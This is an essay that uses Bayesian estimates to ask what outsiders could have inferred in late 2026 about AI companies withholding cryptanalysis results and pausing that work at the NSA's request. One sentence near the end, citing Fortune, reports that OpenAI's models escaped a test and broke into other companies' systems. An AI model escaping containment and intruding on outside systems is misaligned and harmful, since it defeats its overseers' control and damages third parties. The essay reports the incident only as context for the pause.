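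The theoretical breakthrough was Anthropic's work on lattice cryptography, the basis of most of the newer systems meant to resist quantum computers. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, describes how it leaked. Charles Hoskinson, one of many cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the paper's title, a digital fingerprint that would later prove he had known it. Someone else used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. Anthropic released the papers on 30 November. The main result needs a kind of quantum computer that does not yet exist, and would be impractical even with one.

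These papers accounted for all the specific information Aaronson said he had. On the evening of 30 November, an analyst could therefore have read the episode as an ordinary embargo, known to many outside experts, that had just ended. Ben Recht came close to that view the next morning in *Cryptopocalypse* (Recht, 2026), where he condemned the "irresponsible rumor mongering" about AI companies cracking encryption. The NSA issued its warning a day later.

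### How the pause became public

Before 30 November, nobody appears to have publicly inferred that any company had stopped its research. Aaronson, Birch and Cook were discussing whether the companies had unpublished results, which is a different hypothesis. A company may keep working without publishing, or may publish old results after it has stopped.

The pause became public through reporters' sources. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI had recently paused work on potential breakthroughs in cryptography. On 3 December The New York Times added that the NSA had asked for pauses at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. On 6 December VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios story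 *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. In a Reuters story from the same day, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two people said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all paused at the NSA's request, and one of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October.

An outsider could hardly have detected these pauses by watching for publications. Suppose Anthropic normally published new cryptanalysis once every three months. In the six weeks or so before 15 November, we would expect half a publication on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 61% even if nothing had changed. Silence would therefore be at most 1/0.61, or about 1.6, times as likely with a pause as without one. Anthropic's lattice papers then appeared while its research was reportedly on hold,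 and Google's results on RSA appeared in the same month that its research stopped.

OpenAI's October release is an even worse guide. OpenAI seems to have paused in November, so the pause cannot explain a gap in a list it published on 6 October. The private talks or the choice of problems might explain the gap. The people who noticed it were right to be curious, but it was probably not a trace of the pause that later made it look significant.

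### What the outsiders got right and wrong

The suspicion that undisclosed results existed was correct. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the findings to the government, and the findings were unrelated to the lattice papers. Aaronson's vaguer rumours therefore had some basis, although his specific information concerned something else.

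It is less clear whether the suspicion was already correct in October. The companies dated their discoveries only to "recent months" and said they would not publish the exact timelines. VandeHei's account of talks since the summer suggests that they were making rapid progress by then, but they may not yet have had a finished result. Someone who inferred a hidden result from OpenAI's list may have been right at the time or a few weeks too early. The American physicists' silence similarly began before there was a bomb project.

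The rumour of a practical break of RSA has no such support. According to VandeHei, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The joint statement described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that had rattled markets, so the companies had a motive to reassure people. Their actions are better evidence than their statements. Both brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This expensive change fits better with a serious weakness that nobody can yet exploit than with a working break or a false alarm.

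Google's papers do not explain the rumour either. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) reported that people had identified six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google Research as its likely source. Charles Guillemet, the technology chief of the wallet maker Ledger, pointed out that these papers proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long the best existing factoring method takes. They did not make factoring faster. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) also treated the papers as separate from the rumour, and Aaronson had been writing about OpenAI and Anthropic. People who had already heard a rumour about factoring could easily connect it to six new papers on the same subject.

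In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) correctly concluded that much of the early talk looked like a misreading of Aaronson, but that the warnings turned out to have a basis. Sceptics were right on the evidence to reject the claim that RSA had been broken, but some then wrongly assumed that there was nothing to find.

### An estimate for 15 November

Suppose that on 15 November an analyst tries to explain why neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a new attack since July. She considers four possibilities. The companies may be withholding nothing, and the gap is just an ordinary lull, including normal publication delays. Or they may be withholding results for commercial reasons, because they fear misuse, or because the government asked them to. She puts every case that involves a government request in the last group, even if the company would have kept quiet anyway.

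Her prior for no withholding is 70%, since a new attack is good publicity and Anthropic had readily announced two. She gives safety withholding 15%, because a company would obviously want to keep a working attack on common encryption from criminals. Commercial secrecy gets 10%, because a company worried about rivals would more likely hide its method than the result. She gives a government request 5%, because asking companies to stop studying a branch of mathematics would have been a much bigger step than the administration's previous interventions over AI models. Earlier in the year, it had restricted Anthropic's models and, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, asked OpenAI to slow a launch.

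She then estimates how probable each public fact was under each explanation. She treats the two companies' silences as one observation because a single cause could have produced both.

| Explanation | Prior | No new attack from either company | October report that companies were testing models on protocols | Google publishes in November | Probability on 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lapse | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 48% |
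| Commercial secrecy | 10% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Safety withholding | 15% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Government request | 5% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 6% |

For an ordinary lapse the product is 0.70 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.056. The four products add up to 0.117, and 0.056/0.117 is 48%. (The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.)

The October report shifts the estimate only a little, because Anthropic had said openly in July that it was testing its models on ciphers and had helped build a public benchmark for this. Google's publication is half as likely if there was a government request as it would be without one, since officials worried about AI and encryption would probably have approached Google too. They might still have let Google discuss old keys, so the likelihood is not much lower than half.

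The silence alone raises the probability that the companies were deliberately withholding results from 30% to 47%, and the other two facts together bring it to 52%. The probability of a government request rises from 5% to 11%, then falls to 6% after Google's publication. On 15 November, therefore, she had reasonable grounds in the public record to suspect hidden results, but almost none to suspect NSA involvement.

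### The update to 30 November

Over the next two weeks, Aaronson published his posts, the companies did not deny the rumours, and Anthropic released the lattice papers.

| Explanation | 15 November | Aaronson's posts | No denial | Lattice papers appear | Probability on 30 November | Range if its prior odds vary threefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lapse | 48% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 26% | 10–51% |
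| Commercial secrecy | 12% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 12% | 4–28% |
| Safety withholding | 35% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 56% | 30–79% |
| Government request | 6% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 7% | 2–18% |

Aaronson's posts get a ratio of only 2.5 between deliberate withholding for safety and an ordinary lapse, because the coming lattice papers were enough to explain his confidence and his sources in November may have been the same people as in October. The missing denial is weaker evidence, since companies ignore most rumours and Anthropic was about to publish anyway. The lattice papers are evidence against a government request to stop, because a company that had received one would seem less likely to release a new attack.

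For the last column, she varied the prior odds of one explanation at a time, multiplying and dividing them by three, and kept the others in proportion to each other. Safety withholding is the most likely explanation on her original priors, but an ordinary lapse becomes more likely if she triples the prior odds of a lapse. The probability of a government request stays below one in five in every case.

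The Information's report that OpenAI had paused its work also appeared on 30 November, and it changes the probabilities more than all the earlier evidence combined. Suppose such a report had a probability of 0.02 under an ordinary lapse or commercial secrecy, 0.15 under safety withholding and 0.3 under a government request. The last two differ because OpenAI had announced an earlier pause of its own, so an unannounced pause fits an outside request somewhat better. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company said in August it had halted some training after its models escaped a test and broke into other companies' systems.

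This report raises the probability of safety withholding to 75% and that of a government request to 19% (range 7% to 41%). It multiplies the odds of a government request by about 3, whereas all the earlier public evidence had multiplied them by 1.4. For the probability of a government request to reach 50%, the analyst would have needed a prior of about 19% in the autumn.

If the later reports are right, she would have correctly inferred the secrecy but misjudged who had asked for it. By the time of The Information's report she would have put the probability of deliberate withholding at 95%, but still thought it four times as likely that the companies had acted alone. Her categories were also too clear-cut. The companies said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, had restricted access to the findings, and were not publishing their methods. They may well have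 wanted to do much of this anyway.

All these priors and likelihoods were set in December, after the answer had become public, so the hindsight bias that Fischhoff measured may have affected them. The bias could also run in an unexpected direction, because someone anxious not to look wise after the event may set the prior for a government request too low. Nobody can correct this now, but varying the numbers shows which ones matter. If the chance of an innocent silence was 0.2 instead of 0.4, the probability of deliberate withholding on 15 November rises from 52% to 69%. If it was 0.8, the probability falls to 35%. An analyst who had recorded the chance of an innocent silence in September, along with an expected rate of new attacks, would have a much better claim to have learned something from the silence.

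### What remains in dispute

It is still uncertain whether every company paused. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, but VandeHei wrote that this was unclear and that Google had been less involved in the talks. The joint statement does not mention a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asked about the subject on a podcast and said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". His answer fits better with a request having been made than with there having been none, but he did not confirm the details.

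Accounts of the timing also conflict. Faisal's summary of The New York Times, from 4 December, says the NSA made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began, and Reuters' source puts Anthropic's pause in October. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, says the order came in the week of the NSA's warning, but also says Anthropic stopped in October at the agency's request. The earlier date is more likely, since Wheatley was retelling the Reuters story and Reuters did not report an order that week. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, similarly repeats Axios and says that The Next Web had not verified the report. A reader who counts each retelling as a new source will be too confident in these accounts.

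"Request" may be too mild a word, because a company that needs official goodwill to release its next model may not feel free to decline. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compared the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, private interventions were more common than outsiders knew, and a 5% prior was too low, just as a base rate is too low when it omits undiscovered programmes.

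The NSA's proposed rules are vaguer still. According to Reuters, they could require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. Experts quoted in Wheatley's article doubted that the plan could work, because the companies employ many foreign researchers and other countries can do the same mathematics. One of them, Christopher Soghoian, also questioned whether an agency that both breaks and protects codes should see every discovery first, a worry that critics of DES shared in the 1970s.

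If the rules take effect, American companies' silence about cryptanalysis will become much less informative, because a company would say nothing whether it had a dangerous result or a harmless one waiting for clearance. Outsiders would learn more from watching how fast the companies and the government replace their own encryption, which they cannot do without telling thousands of engineers and suppliers.
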